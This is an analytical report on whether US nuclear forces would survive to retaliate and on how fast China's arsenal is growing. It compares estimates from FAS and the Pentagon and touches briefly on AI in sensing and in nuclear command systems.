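# China's nuclear expansion, AI-enabled sensing and the survival of US nuclear retaliation

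## What would have to survive an attack for the United States to retaliate?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear response that the attacker would not accept. The United States has relied on it since the early Cold War, at first against the Soviet Union and today against Russia, China and North Korea. The threat works only as long as no enemy can destroy the US ability to retaliate by striking first. Some analysts ask whether China could one day do that, because it is enlarging its nuclear arsenal and because artificial intelligence (AI) may make it easier to find submarines and missile launchers in the mass of sensor data. Judging either danger requires knowing which American weapons an attacker would need to destroy and how few surviving weapons would still be enough.

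### Why survival matters more than size

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an enemy's attack. A disarming strike is a first strike that destroys so much of an enemy's nuclear force that the attacker could bear the retaliation. Counterforce means targeting an enemy's weapons and command posts rather than its cities and economy. Every disarming strike is therefore a counterforce attack, though a country can also plan counterforce strikes as retaliation. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each side could devastate the other even after being struck first. It can hold whether or not either government has adopted it as a policy.

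If a hypothetical country kept 3,000 warheads at just three airfields, an enemy could destroy them all with a handful of well-aimed weapons. In a crisis the enemy might be tempted to try, and the country, knowing this, might fire early. An enemy would have no such opening against a country with only 100 warheads, all on submarines that nobody can find, because that country could absorb an attack, take time to establish who was responsible, and then retaliate.

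The United States, too, would probably have far fewer warheads after an attack than it has now. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the stockpile, meaning every warhead available to the military, at about 3,700. About 1,930 of these are in storage and would take time to load. The other 1,770 or so are deployed on missiles or at bomber bases. An attack without warning could destroy the stored warheads, the bombers on the ground and the submarines in port. It would probably not destroy the submarines at sea, which carry several hundred warheads between them.

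These are outside estimates, and the official data behind them are becoming scarcer. The US government last published its totals under New START, the arms control treaty with Russia, in 2023, when it reported 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. The estimators have a good record. They had put the stockpile at 3,708 warheads when the government disclosed a figure of 3,748 for September 2023. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the same totals, but the two publications share authors, so the agreement is not an independent check.

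Most of the deployed warheads belong to three forces, which officials call the triad. The figures below come from Kristensen and colleagues and exclude about 100 bombs at air bases in Europe.

| Force | Size in 2026 | Deployed warheads | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo-based missiles | 400 missiles, 450 silos | 400 | Number, hardness, launch on warning |
| Missile submarines | 14 boats, usually 8 to 10 at sea | About 970 | Concealment |
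| Bombers | About 60 with nuclear missions | About 300, stored at bases | Dispersal |

The United States built three kinds of nuclear force largely because each military service wanted a share of the arsenal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The argument that their strengths complement one another came later.

### Missiles in silos

Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are land-based and kept in silos or on mobile launchers. The United States keeps all of its ICBMs in silos, while Russia and China use both. Better tracking of mobile launchers would therefore endanger other countries' missiles but not American ICBMs. A commission set up by Congress recommended in 2023 that the United States consider adding road-mobile ICBMs, but this remains a proposal.

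The United States deploys 400 ICBMs, all Minuteman IIIs, each carrying one warhead of 300 or 335 kilotons. They stand in silos across three fields run from bases in Wyoming, North Dakota and Montana. The Air Force keeps another 50 silos empty but ready for use. The silos' locations are publicly known, so concealment does not protect them.

The large number of US missile silos protects them. Each silo is a separate target, far enough from its neighbors that one explosion will not destroy two, and an attacker unsure which 50 are empty would have to aim at all 450. With two warheads per silo, a common allowance for missiles that fail or miss, the attack would need 900 warheads. Kristensen and Korda put China's entire stockpile at about 620 warheads in January 2026.

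A missile silo is a shaft of reinforced concrete and steel under a massive door, and it can withstand a blast that would flatten an ordinary building at the same distance. To destroy one, an attacker needs missiles accurate enough to land a warhead close by. This hardness costs money. The Air Force must dig new silos for the Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman, and is considering a design assembled from precast concrete sections. Kristensen and colleagues expect that such a design would be cheaper but less hard.

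Supporters and critics of the silos cite much the same facts but judge them differently. Kadlec (2026), testifying to the House Armed Services Committee on behalf of the Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name since 2025), called the ICBM "highly survivable" and said that the silo force sets an "impossibly high bar" for a comprehensive attack. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026), a roundup by a campaign group, calls the silos fixed, known targets that invite a preemptive strike. It also describes the missile fields as a "nuclear sponge", there partly to soak up incoming Russian warheads. The silos make an attack harder because an attacker must use hundreds of warheads against them, but it doesn't follow that many of the missiles would survive.

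To save the missiles themselves, the United States would have to fire them before the attack arrives. This is called launch on warning, though Americans often call it launch under attack. A missile from another continent takes roughly half an hour to arrive. In that time, satellites have to detect the heat of the launch and a second kind of sensor, such as ground radar, has to confirm it. Officers then have to brief the president, the president has to decide, and the order has to reach the launch crews. According to Kristensen and Korda, both the United States and Russia require two independent methods to detect an attack before they authorize a launch, which guards against one faulty sensor starting a war.

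A missile launched on warning escapes an attack rather than surviving it, but an attacker must still consider that it might use 900 warheads on empty silos. To launch on warning, the president would have to decide within minutes, on sensor readings alone, whether to fire missiles that cannot be recalled. The president could instead wait, and the United States could still retaliate if enough other weapons survived. Confidence that the submarines would survive therefore reduces the pressure to launch the silo missiles before they are hit.

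Kristensen and colleagues judge that even the Sentinel ICBM, which will outrange the Minuteman, is unlikely to reach China without flying over Russia. A president retaliating against China with ICBMs would therefore probably have to send them toward Russia and hope that its leaders recognized they were not the target, whereas submarines can fire from other directions.

### Bombers

A surprise attack would probably destroy most of the bombers. The Air Force has 19 B-2s and 46 nuclear-capable B-52s, and assigns about 60 of the 65 to nuclear missions. Fewer are ready on any given day (43 in treaty data from September 2022). The bombers fly from three bases, in North Dakota, Louisiana and Missouri, and do not normally carry nuclear weapons. The weapons are currently stored at only two of those bases.

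Given some days of warning, crews could load the bombers and disperse them. Since 2019 they have practiced moving between a larger number of small airfields, some of them in Canada. An attacker would then have many more places to hit and be less sure which of them mattered. Kristensen and colleagues also report the objection that an enemy with enough long-range weapons could strike many airfields at once, especially those with the tankers that refuel the bombers, or could find aircraft on the ground faster than the Air Force can get them airborne. The bombers' contribution to a second strike therefore depends on a crisis building slowly enough for someone to order them to disperse. The Air Force plans to have nuclear storage at five bases by the 2030s, which will help a little.

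### Missile submarines

US retaliation relies mostly on missile submarines, because the silos depend on a decision made in minutes and the bombers on earlier warning. These submarines, known as SSBNs, are nuclear-powered and carry long-range nuclear ballistic missiles. The Navy has 14, all Ohio-class, with eight based in Washington State for the Pacific and six in Georgia for the Atlantic.

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that eight to ten US ballistic missile submarines are usually at sea. Four or five of these are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, ready to fire promptly, and the others could reach that state in hours or days. Each boat carries up to 20 Trident II missiles with an average of four or five warheads per missile, or about 90 warheads per boat. On those figures, 720 to 900 warheads are usually at sea, including 360 to 450 on hard alert.

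The upper end of that range may be generous. The same authors count 30 to 36 patrols a year, averaging 77 days each, which puts six to eight boats on patrol on a typical day. Part of the gap could come from boats at sea for training or trials. If only the boats on patrol count, the hidden force is nearer 600 warheads than 900, which is still about as many as China's whole stockpile.

Concealment protects submarines at sea. A submerged submarine moves slowly and quietly through a very large volume of water, and an enemy has to find it mainly by sound. Because the Trident missile has a range of more than 12,000 kilometers, a submarine need not approach its target, so an enemy cannot narrow the search to waters near its own coast. More than 60 percent of patrols now take place in the Pacific, whereas nearly all were in the Atlantic during the Cold War. If war came without warning, the four to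 six submarines in port would have no such protection, because an enemy would know where they were.

The Navy plans to retire the oldest Ohio-class boat in 2027 and replace the class with 12 Columbia-class submarines. These will be considerably quieter because they will use electric motors instead of noisier mechanical gears to turn their propellers. Each will have 16 missile tubes, so the new fleet will have room for 192 missiles, compared with 280 in the present one. The first Columbia is about 17 months late, and the Navy may not receive it until March 2029. The Navy's long-term plan so far extends the life of only one Ohio-class boat. If the Navy extends no others, the operational fleet will fall below 12 for about three years, leaving fewer targets for an enemy that had learned to find submarines.

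### Getting the order through

A submarine cannot contribute to retaliation if its crew never hears from the president. The nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and order nuclear use. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2025), the presiding senator said that NC3 "underpins all aspects of nuclear deterrence".

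For the United States to retaliate after an attack, somebody with legal authority to order a strike must be alive and in contact with the military. That person needs a reasonably accurate account of what has happened and which forces remain. The order must travel by a channel that the attack has not cut, and the crew receiving it must be able to verify that it is genuine. Submarines are the hardest to reach, because only very low frequency radio signals penetrate seawater to a useful depth. An attacker who could break this chain of command and communication at any point could prevent retaliation without finding the submarines.

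The United States protects against such losses by having more than one kind of warning sensor and more than one way of sending an order, including aircraft that can take over if ground stations are gone. In the missile fields, five underground launch centers jointly control each group of 50 silos, so losing one center does not prevent its missiles from being launched. The Air Force plans to build 24 centers for the Sentinel missile, compared with 45 now. Kristensen and colleagues infer that some of the new centers may each be responsible for 18 or 19 silos, compared with ten now.

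Such systems already use AI, though apparently not to make decisions. Kristensen and Korda report the prevailing assumption that nuclear-armed states use it for maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and keep it away from launch authority and targeting. Secrecy makes this hard to check. Congress has made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration reaffirmed this in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*.

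Outsiders can count silos from satellite images and submarines at the pier, but not the radio links that would still work an hour into a nuclear war. Any estimate of American retaliation based only on the number of surviving warheads assumes that the launch order would reach the crews who control them.

### How much retaliation is enough?

If an attack left the United States with a single submarine at sea, the country would still have about 90 warheads. Most warheads in the submarine force have a yield of 90 kilotons, about six times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Strategists have disagreed since the Cold War about whether the prospect of retaliation on that scale would deter an attack.

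One camp thinks a few surviving warheads would obviously be enough to deter an attack. Used on large cities, they would kill millions of people, and it is hard to name a war aim that would justify such losses. Most nuclear-armed governments behave as if they agreed. Britain has about 225 warheads and keeps one submarine at sea with about 40 of them. France has about 290. China says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, though how well its current expansion fits that claim is debatable. The Federation of American Scientists said that no nuclear-armed state apart from the United States and Russia sees a need for more than a few hundred weapons, according to The Washington Times (2026). The British and French cases are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries also have the United States as an ally.

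American planners have always required more than this. The current war plan is a family of plans against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, with options for both limited and large strikes, and official strategy since 2020 has aimed to end any nuclear war "at the lowest level of damage possible". This approach requires weapons that can destroy particular military targets. The Navy has fitted its most numerous warhead with a fuze that makes it more effective against such targets, and some submarine-launched missiles carry warheads of only about 8 kilotons for limited strikes.

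The case for this approach rests on credibility. If an enemy destroyed a few American bases and the president could respond only by destroying cities, the enemy would destroy American cities in return, so it might doubt that the president would respond at all. It would have even more reason for doubt if it had attacked an ally instead. Planners therefore want enough surviving warheads to hit military targets while holding others back as a threat. On this reasoning, the number needed grows with the enemy's forces, because each new silo adds a target. The congressional commission of 2023 drew that conclusion, judging existing modernization plans "necessary, but not sufficient" given the threat from both Russia and China. The nuclear guidance of 2024 directs the military to deter Russia, China and North Korea at once, but Kristensen and colleagues point out that it does not require the United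 States to achieve all its war objectives against Russia and China at the same time.

Critics reasonably reply that many of the enemy's silos may be empty by the time the United States retaliates, and striking those would destroy no missiles. A force large and accurate enough to destroy missiles before launch also looks to the enemy like preparation for a disarming strike, which gives it a reason to build more weapons. Defenders can answer that an enemy would probably hold some missiles in reserve, and that airfields, ports and command posts would still be worth hitting.

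We can't use history to decide between the two camps, because both theories predict that no country would have launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state, and none has. The camps disagree about what the leader of another country would fear enough to hold back, and the answer probably depends on the leader and the stakes.

The answer depends on what retaliation is meant to achieve. An attack that destroyed every silo, every bomber and four of eight submarines at sea would leave about 360 warheads. That is too few to carry out American plans against military targets in several countries, and a planner at US Strategic Command would call it a disaster. It is also nine times what Britain keeps at sea. If a few destroyed cities are enough to deter, an attacker who wanted to reduce retaliation to a bearable level would have to either find practically every submarine on patrol and sink them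 close enough together that none could fire first, or keep the launch order from reaching them.

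## How large is China's nuclear force, and how fast is it growing?

China has about 620 nuclear warheads, a sixth as many as the United States and too few for a full attack on the American missile silos. Analysts disagree about how fast its arsenal is growing, which will partly determine whether China has enough for such an attack in the 2030s.

China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, so every figure is an outside estimate. The US Department of Defense publishes the official American estimate in a yearly report to Congress. The latest edition, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), appeared in December 2025, and El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* still referred to it as the newest in November 2026. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) make the main independent estimate, *Chinese nuclear weapons,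 2026*, for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit that tracks nuclear forces. They compare satellite images with parade footage, official statements and what officials tell them privately.

### From the low 200s to about 620

The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020. Its estimate rose to more than 400 in 2022, more than 500 in 2023 and more than 600 in 2024, or about 100 new warheads a year. Growth then seems to have slowed. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's latest assessment that the stockpile "remained in the low 600s through 2024, reflecting a slower rate of production". The Pentagon did not explain the slowdown. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 600 warheads in January 2025 and 620 a year later.

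These estimates are less independent of one another than they look. Kristensen and colleagues count the launchers they can observe and assign warheads to each type. Their total for China exceeds 600 only because they assign up to 160 warheads to the new missile silos; without those, it would be about 460. They assume that China has already made warheads for missiles it is still fielding. Both estimates therefore rely heavily on American intelligence, whose evidence outsiders cannot inspect. Kristensen and colleagues warn of an "echo chamber" in which governments and analysts build on each other's numbers without readers noticing. Chinese officials have called the Pentagon's reports exaggerated, but their government has barely acknowledged the silos and has not denied building them.

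Nearly all of the 620 warheads are in storage. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had deployed perhaps 34 in January 2026, compared with about 1,770 for the United States. They infer this partly from American reports that a few mobile missile units may receive warheads during exercises, and that the submarine on patrol may carry some. China keeps the rest in a central depot in the Qinling mountains and in regional stores, so it would have to move warheads to the missiles before it could use most of its arsenal.

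The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, controls these stores. China removed its defense minister from the commission in 2023, probably for corruption, according to the US Department of Defense, and by early 2025 one of the commission's vice chairmen had stopped appearing at important meetings. Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make Xi Jinping, China's president, unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times.

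### Which weapons can reach the continental United States?

About 480 of the 620 warheads are for missiles that can reach at least part of the continental United States. That total includes the disputed warheads for the new silos. The estimates below come from Kristensen and colleagues, who think China has made or is making about 19 more warheads for launchers not yet in service.

| Weapon | Launchers in 2026 | Estimated warheads | Reaches the continental US? |
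|---|---|---|---|
| DF-31B ICBMs in three new fields | 320 silos, many perhaps empty | 150 | Yes |
| DF-5 ICBMs in silos | 23, rising to 48 | 71 | Yes |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG mobile ICBMs | 104 | 104 | Most of it |
| DF-41 mobile ICBMs | 28 | 84 | Yes |
| DF-26 mobile regional missiles | 300 | About 100 | No |
| JL-3 missiles on submarines | 72 tubes on 6 boats | 72 | Only the northwest, from northern Chinese waters |
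| H-6N bombers | 20 | 20 | No |

The Federation of American Scientists counts about 475 ICBM launchers in China, more than either the United States or Russia has. In December 2025 the Pentagon counted 550 launchers, but only 400 missiles to put in them.

Most of the launchers are new. Since March 2020 China has been building 320 silos in three northern desert fields, with 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The silos are about three kilometers apart and deeper inland than nearly all of China's other ICBM bases, beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. China designed them for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch quickly. In the mountains farther east, China is building 30 silos for the DF-5, an older liquid-fuel missile, which will raise the number of DF-5 silos from 18 to 48. Some DF-5s carry up to five warheads, and others carry a single warhead with a yield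 of several megatons.

China's mobile ICBMs travel on launch vehicles (TELs) that can leave their bases and hide. Most carry a DF-31A or DF-31AG with one warhead and a range of about 11,200 kilometers. The larger DF-41 can carry up to three warheads, and the table assumes that each one carries three. In September 2025 China paraded another mobile ICBM, the DF-61, on a launcher that looks identical to the DF-41's. It is unclear how much the two missiles differ.

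The DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead about 4,000 kilometers, far enough to hit American bases on Guam. The number of launchers has grown from 18 in 2018 to about 300, but Kristensen and colleagues assume only about a third have a nuclear role. The figure of 100 warheads for the DF-26 depends on that assumption and could be well off.

China has six Type 094 missile submarines with 12 tubes each. It has refitted them with the JL-3 missile, which has a range of roughly 10,000 kilometers, up from 7,200 for the JL-2. A JL-3 could reach the northwestern United States from the Bohai Sea in the north, but it could not reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, where the submarines have their main base. To threaten Washington, DC, a submarine would have to sail past northeastern Japan, where American and allied forces would be looking for it. By one estimate,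 the first Type 094s were about a hundred times louder than the quietest Russian or American missile submarines, though the later ones are probably quieter.

The Pentagon describes Chinese submarine patrols as "near-continuous", which seems to mean that one boat is at sea some of the time. On March 8, 2026, satellite images showed all six submarines in port or at the shipyard. China is building more Type 094s and plans a quieter class, the Type 096, whose construction is behind schedule. If both classes serve together, the fleet could grow to between eight and ten boats.

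China's bomber force is small and regional. Kristensen and colleagues cautiously estimate that it has 20 H-6N aircraft with one ballistic missile each. China is developing a longer-range stealth bomber, the H-20, but the head of US Air Force Global Strike Command said in February 2026 that China was "just not there yet".

### Are the new silos loaded?

The Pentagon said in 2024 that China had put missiles in at least some of the new silos. It first gave a number in December 2025, judging that China had "likely loaded more than 100" of the silos. FAS has not been able to confirm this. Korda wrote in January 2026 that his team had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite imagery. Six months later, Kristensen and colleagues reported that they had checked several types of imagery from several companies and found no widespread loading at any of the three silo fields.

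The Pentagon may still be right. Commercial satellites do not watch the fields constantly, so crews could load a silo while none was overhead. Korda points out that American agencies may also have informants or intercepted messages. But loading more than 100 silos means repeating a large outdoor operation more than 100 times, and analysts who found the silos in commercial images might have expected to see more of it.

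In April and May 2024, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers appear over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for anyone to load a missile underneath. They link the covers to US intelligence reports that corruption had left some silos with faulty lids. Crews repairing or replacing the lids would have had to leave the silos open for long periods and protect them from the desert weather.

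A loaded silo may contain a missile without a warhead, and China may already have made warheads for silos that are still empty. It has dug underground facilities at Hami and is digging one at Yumen, and either site could store warheads close to the missiles. The number of loaded silos is therefore a better guide to how many missiles China could fire soon than to how many warheads it owns.

### Can China pass 1,000 warheads by 2030?

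The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China had 620 in January 2026, so it would need at least 380 more. That means adding 95 a year to reach 1,000 by the start of 2030, or 76 a year to reach it by the end of that year. The estimated increase in 2025 was 20. At that pace, China would have about 700 warheads at the start of 2030 and would reach 1,000 in about 2045.

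China seems to have managed the faster pace before, since the Pentagon's figures imply about 100 new warheads a year between 2020 and 2024. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon made its forecast simply by extending the growth of 2019 to 2023. If so, the forecast assumes that the recent slowdown is temporary, and the Pentagon has not publicly explained why it would be. The figure of 20 is also uncertain, because it is the difference between two rounded estimates. If either estimate is off by 30, the stockpile could have grown by 50 warheads or not at all.

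Another way to judge the forecast of 1,000 warheads is to count launchers. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that if China put a single-warhead missile in every new silo, its ICBMs would carry about 600 warheads, up from just over 400 today. The whole stockpile would then be roughly 800. The other 200 would have to come from ICBMs with several warheads each, from additional submarines, or from giving more DF-26s a nuclear role. China could do any of these, and Korda finds the 1,000 figure "increasingly plausible", but nothing published about 2025 shows China building at the rate it would need.

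### Plutonium and the fast-breeder reactors

China's supply of plutonium could limit the growth of its arsenal soon after it reaches 1,000 warheads. In a typical thermonuclear warhead, a first stage containing plutonium sets off a second stage containing uranium. China reportedly stopped making plutonium for weapons in the mid-1980s, and the Pentagon says China has not made large quantities since the early 1990s. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in weapons or available for them.

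Kristensen and colleagues judge that this plutonium could support about 1,000 warheads, which works out to 2.9 kilograms each. Outsiders do not know how much plutonium a Chinese warhead contains, so the limit could be somewhat higher or lower. China would probably need to make more plutonium to go far beyond that limit, and the Pentagon said in 2024 that China would probably have to start this decade.

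The most likely source of plutonium for new warheads is a pair of CFR-600 reactors at Xiapu, on China's southeastern coast. These fast breeder reactors use fast-moving neutrons to turn uranium into plutonium, and can produce more plutonium than they consume. By some estimates, the pair could yield more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. At 2.9 kilograms per warhead, that would be enough for about 110 warheads a year, close to the growth rate in the Pentagon's projections.

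China would first have to get the Xiapu reactors working and extract the plutonium from their spent fuel. The first reactor began running at low power in 2023 and was still being tested in early 2025, though Korda says recent satellite images suggest it may now be operating. The Pentagon said in December 2025 that the second was still under construction. China has finished one plant for extracting plutonium, in Gansu province, and is building two more, the last of which should open in the early 2030s. Any plutonium from Xiapu will therefore affect the size of the arsenal more in 2035 than in 2030.

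China insists that the reactors are for civilian use. Some experts find this believable because fast breeders are a very inefficient way to make weapons plutonium, and other countries have had serious trouble running them. The Pentagon thinks China intends to use the plutonium for warheads. Since 2017, China has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which makes its claim harder to check.

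### The alleged nuclear test

Warhead design also affects how many warheads China can fit on its missiles and how much plutonium it needs. Smaller warheads would let one missile carry several. The Pentagon believes that China is probably seeking weapons with yields below 10 kilotons. China may be able to adapt designs it tested before 1996, but a substantially new design would probably require more nuclear test explosions.

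In February 2026 the US undersecretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a nuclear test explosion on June 22, 2020, and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China's ambassador called the accusation "completely groundless".

The seismic evidence is inconclusive. The organization that monitors the nuclear test ban treaty confirmed that its instruments detected two small events that day near Lop Nur, China's test site. Both were far below the 500-ton yield at which its network can identify a nuclear explosion, so it could not determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors earthquakes and explosions, said a small natural earthquake was possible. The United States has released no further evidence.

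Analysts have seen construction at Lop Nur, including about a dozen new buildings, at least one new tunnel and what may be a second test area. China could be preparing to test, or it could be improving a site where it conducts experiments too small to count as nuclear explosions.

### How good have American forecasts been?

American agencies have been forecasting China's arsenal since the 1980s, and they have missed in both directions.

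| Year and agency | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1984, Defense Intelligence Agency | Over 800 warheads by 1994 | Still in the low 200s in 2020 |
| 1999, Defense Intelligence Agency | Over 460 by 2020 | Low 200s |
| 2020, Pentagon | Low 200s would double within a decade | Passed 400 by 2022 |
| 2021, Pentagon | Up to 700 by 2027 and 1,000 by 2030 | About 620 in January 2026 |
| 2022, Pentagon | About 1,500 by 2035 | Missing from every later edition |

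In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had between 150 and 360 warheads and projected rapid growth. In 2020 the Pentagon had a better idea of the current number but did not foresee the silo fields, whose construction had only just begun. Both times the forecasters misjudged what China's leaders would decide to build, and a more accurate count of existing warheads would not prevent that kind of error.

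The Pentagon has never publicly withdrawn its projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035, but it left the figure out of its 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports. The first two omissions are more significant because those reports still repeated older assessments, while the 2025 report was limited to new information. Kristensen and colleagues show that the projection comes from extending the 2019 to 2023 growth rate for another five years. They consider it possible if China fills its silos and obtains the extra plutonium.

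### The case that the Pentagon undercounts

In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) argues that the official figures are much too low. He is a former Pentagon official who now works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank. Schneider quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". China did outpace the 2020 forecast, but not those of 1984 and 1999.

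Schneider's main objection is that a "massive nuclear expansion" is inconsistent with slower warhead production. He argues that if China had loaded about 30 silos by early 2025, as FAS then estimated, and more than 100 by December, it would have needed at least 70 more warheads for those missiles alone. He also cites satellite evidence that China has been enlarging the factories that make warhead components. The factory expansion is a good reason to expect faster production later. The silo counts are weaker evidence, because China could have made the warheads before it loaded the missiles, or loaded missiles without warheads. The two counts also come from organizations with different sources, so some of the increase may only reflect better information.

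He also disputes the plutonium limit, though the estimates he cites are mixed. In one, China has enough plutonium for 860 to 1,300 warheads, which broadly fits the FAS judgment. In another, the figure is 1,270 warheads by 2030, but China could at least double this with designs that rely more on highly enriched uranium. That possibility is serious because China reportedly began operating two large new enrichment plants in 2023. Plutonium limits how many warheads of the present kind China can make, but different designs might avoid that limit.

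The number of warheads per missile could matter even more. FAS assumes each DF-31 carries one warhead, because carrying several would require smaller warheads and shorten the missile's range. General Cotton told Congress in 2023 that one version of the missile could carry several, which contradicted an earlier Air Force assessment. Nobody has publicly resolved the discrepancy. If he was right and China has enough small warheads, each loaded silo would add more warheads than FAS counts.

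Some of Schneider's larger numbers are hard to accept. He writes that the Defense Intelligence Agency credited China with 700 ICBMs and at least 132 submarine-launched missiles by 2025, but six submarines with 12 tubes each can carry only 72, so these look like forecasts for a later year. He also cites the analyst Richard Fisher's projection that China will have between 6,328 and 8,260 warheads by 2035. Even the lower figure would require roughly 600 new warheads a year, six times the fastest pace the Pentagon has reported. Schneider suggests the Pentagon may have been deceived by Chinese disinformation, but he offers no direct evidence.

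Senior American officials have made similar claims. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said in February 2026 that China might achieve parity within four or five years. In November President Trump said it could catch up within the next decade, according to Qatar Day's *Trump Says China Expanding Nuclear Arsenal at Rapid Pace* (2026). China would have to add more than 600 warheads a year to match the American stockpile of 3,700 in five years, or about 300 a year to match it in ten. Some officials reply that the comparison should be between the forces each side has ready, not total stockpiles. By that measure China is even further behind, with about 34 deployed warheads, although it could close much of the gap by moving warheads out of storage.

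China is unlikely to settle the argument by publishing its own figures. It has always refused to negotiate reductions with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. When the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

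The Pentagon's forecast of 700 warheads by 2027 can be checked sooner than the one for 2030. If China is adding 76 to 95 warheads a year, it will reach about 700 around the start of 2027, whereas at 20 a year it would have only about 640 by then. But the Pentagon's figures run about a year behind, so its count for the end of 2027 may not be public until late 2028.

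## What could a larger arsenal do for China?

China's leaders have not explained why they want so many more warheads. In *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, Cunningham (2023) wrote that policymakers and scholars outside China did not know the reason. Researchers have since studied more Chinese speeches and military texts, but they still disagree about the reason.

A larger arsenal might make China more confident that it could retaliate after an American first strike. It might discourage the United States from defending Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, or from using nuclear weapons in a war there. In the worst case, it might let China destroy the American arsenal in a disarming strike. The same missile could serve more than one of these purposes, and governments find new uses for weapons they already own. The arsenal's capabilities therefore matter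 as much as Xi Jinping's reasons for wanting it.

### Making sure that China could retaliate

According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), China had about 290 warheads in 2019, and only a minority were on missiles that could reach the continental United States. An American first strike might have destroyed most of those missiles, and missile defenses might have stopped some of the rest. If China had 100 warheads within range, a first strike destroyed 90 percent of them, and defenses intercepted half of the rest after launch, five would get through. With 480 warheads, roughly the number China may now have for missiles of that range, 24 would. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why a country that planned only to retaliate could still want a much larger force.

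Drawing on Chinese-language sources that Western scholars have largely overlooked, Zhang argues that China has always built its nuclear force against whichever country its leaders saw as the main enemy. At first they thought a small force would be enough. In 1958 Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. After border clashes in 1969, China built mainly against the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, once China could strike back at Soviet cities, its leaders judged the force sufficient and stopped producing fissile material. That force could do almost nothing to the United States, which was then close to being an ally.

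According to Zhang, Beijing came to see the United States as its main enemy after 2011 and decided the size of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. China still wanted to be able to strike back reliably, but the new enemy had missile defenses and was better at destroying missiles on the ground, so the old force no longer met that standard.

Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *China's misunderstood nuclear expansion*, put more of the responsibility on Washington, arguing that China is adding missiles in response to improvements in US counterforce weapons and missile defenses. This is a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. Fravel and colleagues call it "entangled" because conventional weapons contribute to it as well as nuclear ones. A US conventional missile based near China, for example, might destroy a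 Chinese nuclear launcher without the president having to order nuclear use.

Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, agrees that Chinese planners worry about such weapons but doubts that they explain a buildup this large. The United States improved its forces gradually and fairly openly, whereas China started three large silo fields almost at once. China did not react this way when Ronald Reagan announced his missile defense program in 1983, or when George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002. Zhang's answer is that in both years China's leaders did not yet regard the United States as the main enemy. But this makes a political judgment about the United States a large part of the explanation, which brings Zhang close to Zhao's position.

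Zhao also finds silos an odd response to missile defense. China could instead have built more maneuverable missiles or better decoys, or prepared to launch from directions that American radars cover poorly. Russia, which shares China's worry about American defenses, chose new kinds of delivery system, but it already had a large arsenal and a treaty limited its numbers. Zhao does grant that silos help against a disarming strike. At two warheads per silo, attacking the 320 new silos would take 640 American warheads, more than a third of those now deployed, and the United States might have to target the empty silos too.

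Zhao gives two other reasons to doubt that American weapons were the main cause of the buildup. First, shortly before foreign researchers found the silo fields, senior Chinese experts, some of them military, were arguing that the existing deterrent was still largely credible. Many have told Zhao privately that they do not understand the military reason for the buildup. Second, Chinese state media dismissed the silos as windmills. If American weapons were the main cause, the government had good reason to say so and put pressure on Washington.

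The experts' surprise may show only that Xi did not consult them. But it weakens the idea that the buildup came from a careful calculation of how many missiles would survive, because these experts would have done that calculation.

China may already have reached the goal. Zhao thinks China's missiles on land, at sea and in the air already amount to a solid second-strike capability, according to Adevărul's *Planurile nucleare ale Chinei pentru 2026*, a Romanian news report. A planner in Beijing might disagree, because China's bombers cannot reach the continental United States, its submarines spend much of their time in port, and nearly all its warheads are in storage. Cheng (2025) surveys the research in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* and reports that several scholars still see secure retaliation as the main aim.

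The goal of secure retaliation explains why China would want more missiles than it had in 2019. But it sets no upper limit on the arsenal, because any improvement in American targeting or defenses could justify another increase. Zhang accepts this and expects the arsenal's eventual size to depend heavily on which of these capabilities the United States builds.

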